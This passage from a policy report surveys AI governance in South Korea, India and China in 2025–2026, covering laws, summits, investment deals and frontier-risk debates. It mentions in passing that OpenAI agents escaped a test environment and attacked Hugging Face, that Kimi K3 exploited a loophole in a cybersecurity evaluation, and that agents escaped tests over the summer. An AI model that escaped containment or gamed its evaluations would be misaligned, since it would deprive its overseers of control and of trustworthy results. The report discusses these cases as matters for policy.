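| Generative AI | Disclose that realistic images, video and audio are AI-generated | Companies offering such services in Korea |

High-impact fields include nuclear safety, drinking water, transport, health care and lending, according to *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026). A company that is unsure whether its product counts as high-impact can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can take 30 more. The ministry interprets the category narrowly, as fully automated systems in critical sectors. It thought that highly autonomous cars might qualify one day. Software that ranks loan applicants but leaves the decision to a bank clerk would presumably not qualify.

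A model counts as high-performance only if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It must also meet criteria such as using state-of-the-art technology and having a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that developers may have to manage risks throughout a model's life and report the outcome to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT issues package of regulations* summarises a draft notice that also covers incident management.

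The ministry's belief that no model in the world qualified is surprising, because the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI used several times 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. Either the other criteria excluded Grok or the ministry lacked the information to judge, since labs rarely publish these figures. Officials also called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025.

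The Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects users or markets in Korea. A company without an office there must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds: ₩1 trillion in global annual revenue, ₩10 billion in Korean sales, or a million daily users in Korea. OpenAI and Google passed them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). Anthropic's revenue is almost certainly well above the first threshold too.

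The ministry can fine a company for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or ignoring an order to correct a violation, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. The maximum fine of ₩30 million is negligible for a company the size of Google, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The representative is probably more useful to the government than the fine, because officials can question someone in South Korea.

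### The grace period and the amendments

The ministry promised not to investigate companies or impose penalties before late January 2027, a year after the Act took effect, and said it might extend this grace period. It also set up a support desk to advise companies on whether the law covers them.

Lawmakers proposed nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Some would loosen the law, for instance by no longer requiring a label when AI has only corrected a picture's colours. A bill from a member of the small Progressive Party would classify software that assigns and manages workers as high-impact. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

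The bill closest to frontier regulation came from the conservative opposition. Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues want the state to designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argue that the present law doesn't adequately address such models or the cyberattacks they make possible. Designation would let officials act on a model's danger regardless of how much computing power was used to train it, but the government would still need people who can measure that danger.

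The government is preparing its own amendments. In September a study group that had been reviewing the Act began drafting clauses and was also considering AI agents and AI that controls machines, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that ministries should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. The one exception is a separate law for defence and security, which the Act does not cover, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026).

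### Objections from start-ups and civil-society groups

Start-ups complained that the Act was vague and had come too early. The Startup Alliance, an industry support group, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and found that 98% had no system for complying and nearly half did not know the law's details. Mok quotes the group's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asking, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" CCIA (2025), a trade association whose members include American companies such as Google and Amazon, also asked the ministry for more precise definitions and objected to how it would decide which systems were high-impact.

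Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, replied that the aim was "not to stop AI development through regulation". He conceded that the law was imperfect and said it had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", according to CoinGeek's *South Korea’s AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). The start-ups' complaint about vagueness is fair, because the ministry's narrow interpretation protects them for now, but a later minister could interpret the same words more broadly.

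The day after the law took effect, Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, and other human rights groups said it contained almost nothing to protect citizens. They mainly objected that the "users" whom the Act protects are largely the hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy AI systems. Patients and loan applicants affected by those systems have few rights under it. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* also found that most businesses that use AI without building it escape serious responsibility, and called the framework "largely an empty shell".

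Kim's reply that the law is a starting point is a weaker answer to these critics, since the ministry itself chose the narrow interpretation and the grace period. Lee has also set a tougher standard for leaks of personal data. On 16 July he said that penalties should "far exceed" the cost of protecting the data, because only then would companies make a genuine effort, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee urges stronger safeguards against privacy breaches, deepfake crimes*. A ₩30 million fine falls short of that standard for almost any company that can train a large model.

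### State-backed models

Lee's ambition requires Korean models, so in August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build "sovereign" foundation models with state-funded processors and data. The teams were led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Their models were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones, and the ministry would drop the weakest teams along the way. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI and Naver, Korea's largest internet company. The evaluators decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

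The US order of June 2026 gave the programme a stronger justification than national pride. Two days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for Korea to develop its own foundation model and use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the specialised memory that AI processors need, which gives Korea unusual leverage. But refusing to sell the memory would hurt Korea badly, because semiconductors account for about 40% of its exports, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026).

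Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, ran LG AI Research before he joined the government. In September he listed further projects, including a model specialised in security and a frontier model. No Korean model is at the frontier yet, and one at 95% of the leaders' level would soon fall behind if the leaders kept improving at their present speed. But a bank that lost access to an American model would still be much better off with such a Korean model than with none.

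### What Korea offered the AI companies and what it got

On 1 October 2025 Sam Altman met Lee and the heads of Samsung and SK in Seoul. Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply memory chips for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, with a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month. They would also use ChatGPT in their own businesses. OpenAI agreed to study sites for data centres in Korea, including some in the regions outside Seoul where Lee wants new industry. Lee's government offered to consider relaxing the rules that separate industrial groups from financial companies, which would make it easier to finance chip factories.

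At the end of that month Korea hosted the APEC summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Gyeongju. Jensen Huang of Nvidia met Lee there and promised to sell Korea more than 260,000 advanced processors, about 50,000 for government projects and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Korea had roughly 65,000 at the time. Korea's gain was Nvidia's commitment to supply the processors while buyers all over the world were waiting for them.

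On 17 June 2026, the science ministry announced a memorandum between OpenAI and Korea's AI safety institute to work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and on tests that reflect the Korean language and society. Korea was the fourth country to reach such an agreement, after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to IANS's *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The ministry described joint work and an exchange of technical information, which is less than the early access to models that Britain's AISI gets.

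At an AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July, Lee asked technology chief executives to invest and promised them infrastructure and a population trained to use AI, according to Newspim's *李대통령 "대한민국 'AI 황금시대'* (2026). He also told them Korea was politically stable, arguing that it had shown its democracy was mature by coming through its recent crisis. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with Korean companies, including Samsung and SK hynix, at an event he attended. His office valued the agreements at about $950 billion, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng thống Hàn Quốc* reported. Google also courted Korea during Lee's first year, according to 윤 (2026), in *'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제*.

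The $950 billion is about half of South Korea's annual output, so it must cover many years of orders or include plans that may never become contracts. The letters of October 2025 were also statements of intent, and Nvidia's deliveries will run until about 2030. Chip sales are the clearest gain so far. Semiconductors have grown from about a fifth of exports in 2024 to about two fifths now. Most of that growth would probably have happened without the presidential meetings, because everyone who builds data centres needs memory.

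Lee is trying to turn the demand into construction at home. In June 2026 his government announced three "megaprojects", in semiconductors, data centres and AI that controls machines. In August he told officials to start them as soon as possible, deregulating where necessary, according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026).

### Lee's speeches on risk

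In September 2025 Lee chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI. He recalled that the UN's founders had faced the threat of nuclear weapons and said it was time to "explore new governance structures" for AI, according to TRT World's *South Korea calls on UNSC, global community to unite*.

He has sounded less worried about that kind of danger since July 2026. On 16 July he said that Koreans might soon live alongside AI that surpassed human intelligence, but the crisis he feared was that Korea would "fail to make good use of it". The harms he discussed were data leaks and deepfakes. On 24 July, in San Francisco, he compared AI to the discovery of fire, three days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

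At the UN General Assembly on 22 September he called AI both an opportunity and a crisis. The crisis he described was inequality and young people's fear for their jobs. He proposed a "global AI basic society", in which every country shares the benefits, and a "Global AI Hub" in Korea for international organisations, development banks and companies, according to the text OhmyNews published. The passage on AI did not mention loss of control. A month later he described an all-out global contest between states over AI, and at the APEC summit in November he discussed poorer countries' access to chips and energy (The Korea Times' *Lee urges APEC economies to harness AI for growth* (2026)).

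Bae responded to the labs' call for a slowdown on 16 September, writing, "We cannot afford to slow down AI now," as inews24's *배경훈 부총리* (2026) reported. He argued that a leader that slows down is in a very different position from a country still catching up. He instead proposed "speed responsibility", meaning fast development with brakes that work.

The presidential committee took the same position on 1 October at a seminar on the slowdown. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, wanted Korea to build its own frontier models and strengthen testing and control even faster, according to ET News' *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”* (2026). Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, which competes for state support, said Korea should consider restraint only after acquiring AI that can improve itself. Amodei was alarmed by this same capability.

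Bae is right that a Korean pause would do little for global safety while American and Chinese labs continued. But the brakes he describes hardly exist yet. At the same seminar, Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said that the existing categories of high-impact AI and computing power could not adequately manage frontier risks, according to inews24's *하정우 부위원장* (2026).

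### Why Korea signed neither Call

South Korea was not on the original list of the Call for Control in September, and it did not sign the Paris Call in November. No official reason is on record for either decision. The Korean press paid little attention. SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* and 민 (2026), in *美 “AI 국제적 통제 거부” vs EU “위험 관리 나서야*, both noted the absence of the United States and China from the September statement but did not discuss Korea's.

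Neither text asks for a slowdown, so the refusal to slow down is not a sufficient explanation. The Call for Control does ask for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Korean law requires neither, and both would one day apply to Korea's own frontier model. Lee may also have wanted to avoid irritating Washington, although other members of Pax Silica signed the Call for Control. Korea was a founding member of that group, and its vice foreign minister went to the United States to sign the November declaration in person, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*.

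The September decision is especially odd given Lee's own speech to the General Assembly the day after the Nordic launch. He said that countries that are able and willing to cooperate should begin without waiting for everyone to agree. He was speaking about global problems in general, but Stubb and Støre could have used the same argument to defend their statement.

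## India: access and scale ahead of new law

India has so far not passed a general AI law like those of Japan and South Korea. On 5 November 2025 its IT ministry published guidelines that rely on existing laws and voluntary promises. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government has focused on getting AI to as many of India's 1.4 billion people as possible, which for now means using foreign models and attracting foreign money.

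### Guidelines in place of a law

A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee chose to govern the uses of AI, through bodies such as the central bank, rather than the underlying technology. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines advise against licences and mandatory approvals unless regulators consider them necessary, so a compulsory test before release would need special justification.

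The committee thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks. The Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code apply to using deepfakes to impersonate people. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to companies that train models on personal data without consent, although it was not yet in force when the committee relied on it. The committee also found gaps. The 2000 Act shields "intermediaries", which include cyber cafés, from liability for other people's content, but this protection does not fit a model that writes the content itself. India's ban on prenatal sex selection also needs a review, because AI that reads scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

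In December 2025 the government overstated the guidelines in a Press Information Bureau announcement titled *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*. The guidelines are not binding, and any real limits come from the older laws. India's first binding duties specific to AI, which concern deepfakes, took effect on 20 February 2026. They apply only to intermediaries, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, and do not require labs to test models for dangerous abilities.

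The committee listed loss of control among six kinds of risk. It recommended human review at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers where AI acts too fast for people to follow, as in algorithmic trading. These precautions suit a bank or power company that uses AI, but they would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment in July. The committee also warned that geopolitical instability could disrupt the supply of AI, seven months before Washington's order took Fable 5 offline.

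India's AI Safety Institute is supposed to test systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent the country in the international network of institutes. It has no power to license a model or order a shutdown. The committee described it as "recently established" in November 2025, but on 29 July 2026 the government said it was still setting the institute up, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*.

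### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in a developing country. About 20 heads of state attended, including Macron, as did Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Bill Gates pulled out hours before his speech, according to Mint's *India pitches inclusive AI roadmap to the world*.

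Modi presented AI as something poorer countries should welcome. He told the summit on 19 February that India saw "fortune" in AI where others saw fear, according to PMINDIA, his office's website. He wanted AI to be a "global common good" and criticised countries and companies that treat it as a strategic asset to develop in secret. He argued that millions of young people could make AI safer if developers shared their code. Sharing code does help fix many software flaws, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its weights are published. To explain human control, he compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver.

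The US had a different idea of sharing. A White House adviser had said the day before that allies, including India, should build their AI products on American technology, according to The Indian Express' *Fortune and future in AI, not fear… it's for global good*. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that full self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, while Arthur Mensch of Mistral warned that every government and hospital needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". It adds that India joined Pax Silica on the sidelines. Indian users still lost access to Fable 5 when it went offline less than four months later.

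The declaration appeared late on 21 February, a day later than expected. The official text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's later *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran all endorsed it. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

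The wider support came with weaker language on safety. The Bletchley declaration had warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, but the New Delhi text does not mention frontier models or loss of control. It never uses the word "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times. Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcomes a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. Most of the rest concerns affordable access, skills, science and energy. Britain endorsed the text, although a year earlier it had refused to sign the Paris statement because it considered that statement too weak on security.

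The companies' promises changed in a similar way. In 2023 the leading labs had agreed to let governments test their models before release. In New Delhi, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Indian firms including Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Soket made two voluntary commitments:

- Publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI, before the next summit, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills.
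- Test their systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

The first may be harder for small firms than for Google. Abhivardhan, who heads the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, told Mint that start-ups lacked the engineers to prepare such data. The second could help safety as well as access, because safeguards tested mainly in English may fail in Tamil or Bengali.

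Nolan quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was less satisfied. He said people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever", but the official outcome included neither subject.

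### What the companies and India want from each other

India offers the labs users and engineers on a scale that few countries can match. Altman said around the time of the summit that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week, and Anthropic called India its second-largest market. The labs have given away paid plans to win these users. In November 2025 OpenAI made one of its plans free for a year in India, and Google gave customers of the telecoms company Jio 18 months of its premium Gemini plan.

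| Company | Announced at or before the summit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | First customer of a data-centre business run by Tata Consultancy Services |
| Anthropic | A new office in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry |
| Google | $30 million for AI in government, $30 million for AI in science and a climate technology centre |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion for India, promised in 2025, and a pace of spending that would reach $50 billion across developing countries by 2030 |

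Google had also promised $15 billion in October 2025, mostly for a data-centre hub at Visakhapatnam on the east coast.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* reported that he later claimed over $250 billion for infrastructure alone. These totals are hard to reconcile with the individual pledges. The two largest came from Indian conglomerates, with Reliance pledging $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both spent evenly, they would invest a little over $50 billion in the first two years.

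The government gives foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. It expects AI data centres to add about 26 gigawatts of electricity demand by 2032, roughly as much as developers have reserved in France. *If India wants to play 'landlord' in AI ecosystem*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that India may gain little because the hardware is imported, most of the jobs end with construction, and the models in the data centres may belong to others.

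India also funds its own models. The IndiaAI Mission, a public programme started in 2024, has about $1.2 billion over five years and rents out more than 45,000 processors at subsidised prices. It supports 20 proposals for Indian models, many designed for Indian languages, according to Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. By July 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million hours of processor time. Meta used more than three times as much to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024.

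### From the June order to the Call for Control

Modi attended the Evian summit as a guest and spoke at the working lunch on 17 June, five days after the American order. He did not mention the order, but he asked for access to frontier models to be "broad and inclusive". In his full remarks, published by PMINDIA, he argued that democracies needed the models to protect their critical infrastructure, and that no country could be secure in cyberspace unless all were. The second argument is also a reason to share defensive tools with countries that are not democracies, so it does not quite fit with the first. Limiting the request to democracies made it easier for Washington to accept and matched what Macron was asking for.

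Modi also proposed common standards and testing frameworks, citing civil aviation and shipping as models. He had called for a similar global AI compact in February, in an interview reported by the Russian site Gazeta.ru. Aviation depends on binding rules and certification, neither of which Modi has proposed for AI. He endorsed the Pope's call for "meaningful human control" but spoke more about deepfakes and children's safety, and did not describe loss of control as a separate danger.

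Indian officials raised the "kill switch" a week later, at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington. Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had mentioned that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*, 26 June 2026). Even taken at face value, the assurance would not oblige Washington to grant access to the next model.

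India was not among the original signatories when Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control in September. The next day its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries to ensure that "our concerns do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'*. At the UN General Assembly on 26 September, he defended every nation's right to develop its own models, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Neither remark explains India's absence. Kenya and South Africa signed, and the Call asks for every region to have access to testing expertise, which is close to what India wants.

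India's officials answered the labs' request for a slowdown more directly. IT ministry sources said on 21 September that India had no reason to pause its research because "we are not at the frontier end of it". They also promised to tighten the rules on incident reports, including their deadlines and content, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Tighter reporting rules could matter more than the guidelines. Since 2022 India has required companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. However, this duty is better suited to victims than to labs. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and broke into an Indian bank, the bank would have to report first, and might not know whose agent it was.

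### Would strict rules lock in the leaders' advantage?

Indian ministers have made parts of an argument against strict frontier rules, and many developing countries find the argument persuasive. Its supporters say that the United States and China reached the frontier without such rules, that introducing them now would raise the cost of catching up, and that a slowdown would keep the current order of countries in place. They also say that a few institutes in rich countries would do the testing, and so would in effect decide which models poorer countries could build or use. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, made a related complaint to the UN in September, saying that developing countries must be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets".

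The argument is weaker against testing duties than against a slowdown, because the rules so far apply only to very large models. If a single Indian project had received all 9.3 million hours of subsidised processor time, its model would have been near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Split among hundreds of projects, the time would not bring any of them close. The heaviest duties would fall on the labs India is trying to catch. India would have more to lose from rules that discouraged companies from publishing weights, since its developers can build on open models without paying for the training.

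India lost access to frontier models in 2026 because of an American export order, not a testing law or treaty. American officials might have had less reason to act alone if they had accepted the results of a common international test of the models' safeguards, although Trump's dislike of international oversight makes that far from certain.

The argument against the ministers' position starts with India's exposure to AI built elsewhere. India "can certainly become the victim" of a frontier model even if it does not build one, the lawyer Prashant Mali told The Free Press Journal. The country is unusually exposed because so much of daily life there depends on a few shared digital systems. More than a billion people have a number in its identity database, and its instant payments network handles over 20 billion transactions a month. The guidelines recommend connecting AI to these systems. Britain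 had its own testers for Claude Mythos Preview in April, but a country without testers has to trust the developer or wait for an ally to test the model.

Some of the people closest to the policy now seem to agree. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access, after AI agents had repeatedly escaped from their tests over the summer. Ravindran's committee had advised against a separate law only on its "current assessment of risks", which predates Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, has also warned that advanced AI could be used for cyberattacks, fraud and election interference.

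India could ask more of the labs than most countries without a frontier developer can. A lab that delayed a release in India to avoid a test would risk losing one of its largest groups of users to a competitor. The government would first need an institute able to do the testing, and would have to accept that some of the promised data centres might go elsewhere.

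## China: state control at home and a bid to shape world rules

China has no general AI law either, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. But since 2023 companies have had to satisfy officials before they launch a chatbot for the Chinese public. These binding rules mostly cover the content AI systems produce. Government guidance on what the most capable models might do, such as hack a power grid or escape their developers' control, is still largely voluntary, though officials now promise to legislate.

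### Registration, tests and labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the 2023 rules. They cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, but not AI that a company or laboratory uses only internally. Providers must use lawfully obtained data and models and exclude content that threatens national security or offends "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any public chatbot, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

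A technical standard explains how to do the assessment. Under the 2024 version, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a third set. The third set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

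Eight of the 31 risks come under socialist values and nine under discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None concerns a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to put a visible label on AI-generated material and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users. Police and courts handle some abuses of AI. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that police detained a person in Jiangsu province for using AI to invent a story that two officials had been punished. It also reports that two people who developed an AI app to produce obscene content were sentenced to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months. Both have appealed.

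### Guidance on dangerous capabilities

A separate set of documents deals with dangerous capabilities. A national standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The 2024 and 2025 editions both discussed loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The third edition, of September 2026, goes further, warning that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" that could take it beyond human control, according to a Korea Times column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Companies face no penalty for ignoring the frameworks.

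CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system of duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The government has not proposed putting independent monitors inside the labs, as Amodei has proposed doing. The system could work well for a chatbot running on a Chinese company's servers, because the regulator can order the company to change it or switch it off. It suits open-weight models, the speciality of Chinese labs, much less well. The 2023 rules regulate services, so it is unclear what a lab must do when it only publishes a model's weights for others to download.

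Chinese models already show some of the behaviour that alarmed Americans in July. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the American company Frontier Security, cited in a Korea Times column. The column also mentions a paper, co-authored by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". Responding to the American debate, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter such risks, and said developers might have to speed up until they could "also feel the risks".

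### The statement of 3 November and the Qiushi essay

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up AI legislation. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, the agency wants safety standards and ethical guidelines that cover AI systems from development to use. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and security flaws. To ease the burden, companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for supervised testing. The report names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies affected.

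Standards that apply from development onward could cover models that a lab uses internally, which the 2023 rules exclude and the EU's AI Act mostly excludes. But Wang gave no such detail, and Chinese officials have promised a law before. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 but had dropped the specific reference by 2025. In May 2026 a vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, again listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). China usually regulates particular problems first and writes a national law once conditions are ready, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a note by the firm AFD China. The note's own list of priorities covers the next three to five years.

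Also in November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay whose title translates as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's readers are mainly party officials, so publishing the essay there signals to them that the subject is respectable. It is also a change from September, when a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered American warnings of extinction by condemning "fearmongering".

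The Qiushi essay may be less significant than it seems, because it is not a decision by the leadership and the state's own frameworks had already discussed loss of control for two years. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. On that view, the essay brought the party's journal into line with what Chinese specialists already thought. Its claim about human survival is new, however, and goes well beyond anything Xi Jinping has said in public.

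Xi's language is milder and quite consistent. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he asked for laws, risk monitoring and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'*. He has not said which models or capabilities he thinks might escape human control.

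### The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, calling for equal rights for all countries to develop AI and for a UN body to govern it. In July 2025 his premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, the city China suggested for its headquarters. Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. The organisation is meant to help countries, especially poorer ones, share technology, coordinate their AI strategies and agree rules and standards.

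It would therefore differ from the body that Finland and Norway want. Their Call for Control, which China did not sign, suggests an institution that could verify what developers do. The Chinese proposal is mostly about access and development, which appeal more to governments that have no frontier lab and want cheap computing power. At the 2026 conference, on 17 July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

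Beijing prefers the UN partly because China has a veto in the Security Council and many friends among the developing countries that make up most of the General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. China has no seat in the G7, whose members discussed sharing restricted American models partly to defend themselves against China. When Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slowdown in September, the state-run China Daily complained of exclusion, comparing their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", CNA reported.

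China also takes part in AI diplomacy outside the UN. It signed the declarations at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, and in May 2025 it held an AI dialogue with Britain at which both sides supported the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It seems to accept meetings outside the UN if it takes part from the beginning.

Technical standards are a quieter way for China to influence other countries. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), and has joined other countries in proposing a guideline on deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, meaning sabotage through their training data. China's role in safety is smaller than the total suggests, because 49 of the standards are for particular applications, such as smart cities and manufacturing.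 But a country that buys a Chinese system for its factories or water supply may well adopt the standards that come with it.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

The United States and China held one round of official AI talks under President Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and it produced no results. But that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

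After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government confirmed a new formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in the earlier Geneva round, China seemed to treat the talks as one way to keep relations stable, much like earlier climate talks, while the American side was more interested in specific security risks.

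The first session took place in the United States in September, just before Xi's state visit. He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussion as part of wider trade talks. With economic officials in charge, AI safety has to share time with soybeans and tariffs, but it is also discussed in the one channel that both leaders are determined to keep open.

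On 24 September, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meeting next in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". Asked about Trump's favourite term, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

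The agreement imposes no obligations on labs and does not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would make and take the calls. A call would probably be most useful if one country's AI agent broke into the other's systems without orders. A Tsinghua University scholar cited by the newsletter AI Safety in China warned that a government could mistake such a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The call would help only if the other side believed it, since a government that had ordered an attack would also blame a malfunction.

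Each government must also learn of an incident before it can tell the other. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. China may be closer to having such rules than the United States, which has state laws but no federal one. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, and the November plans would add disclosure by AI developers.

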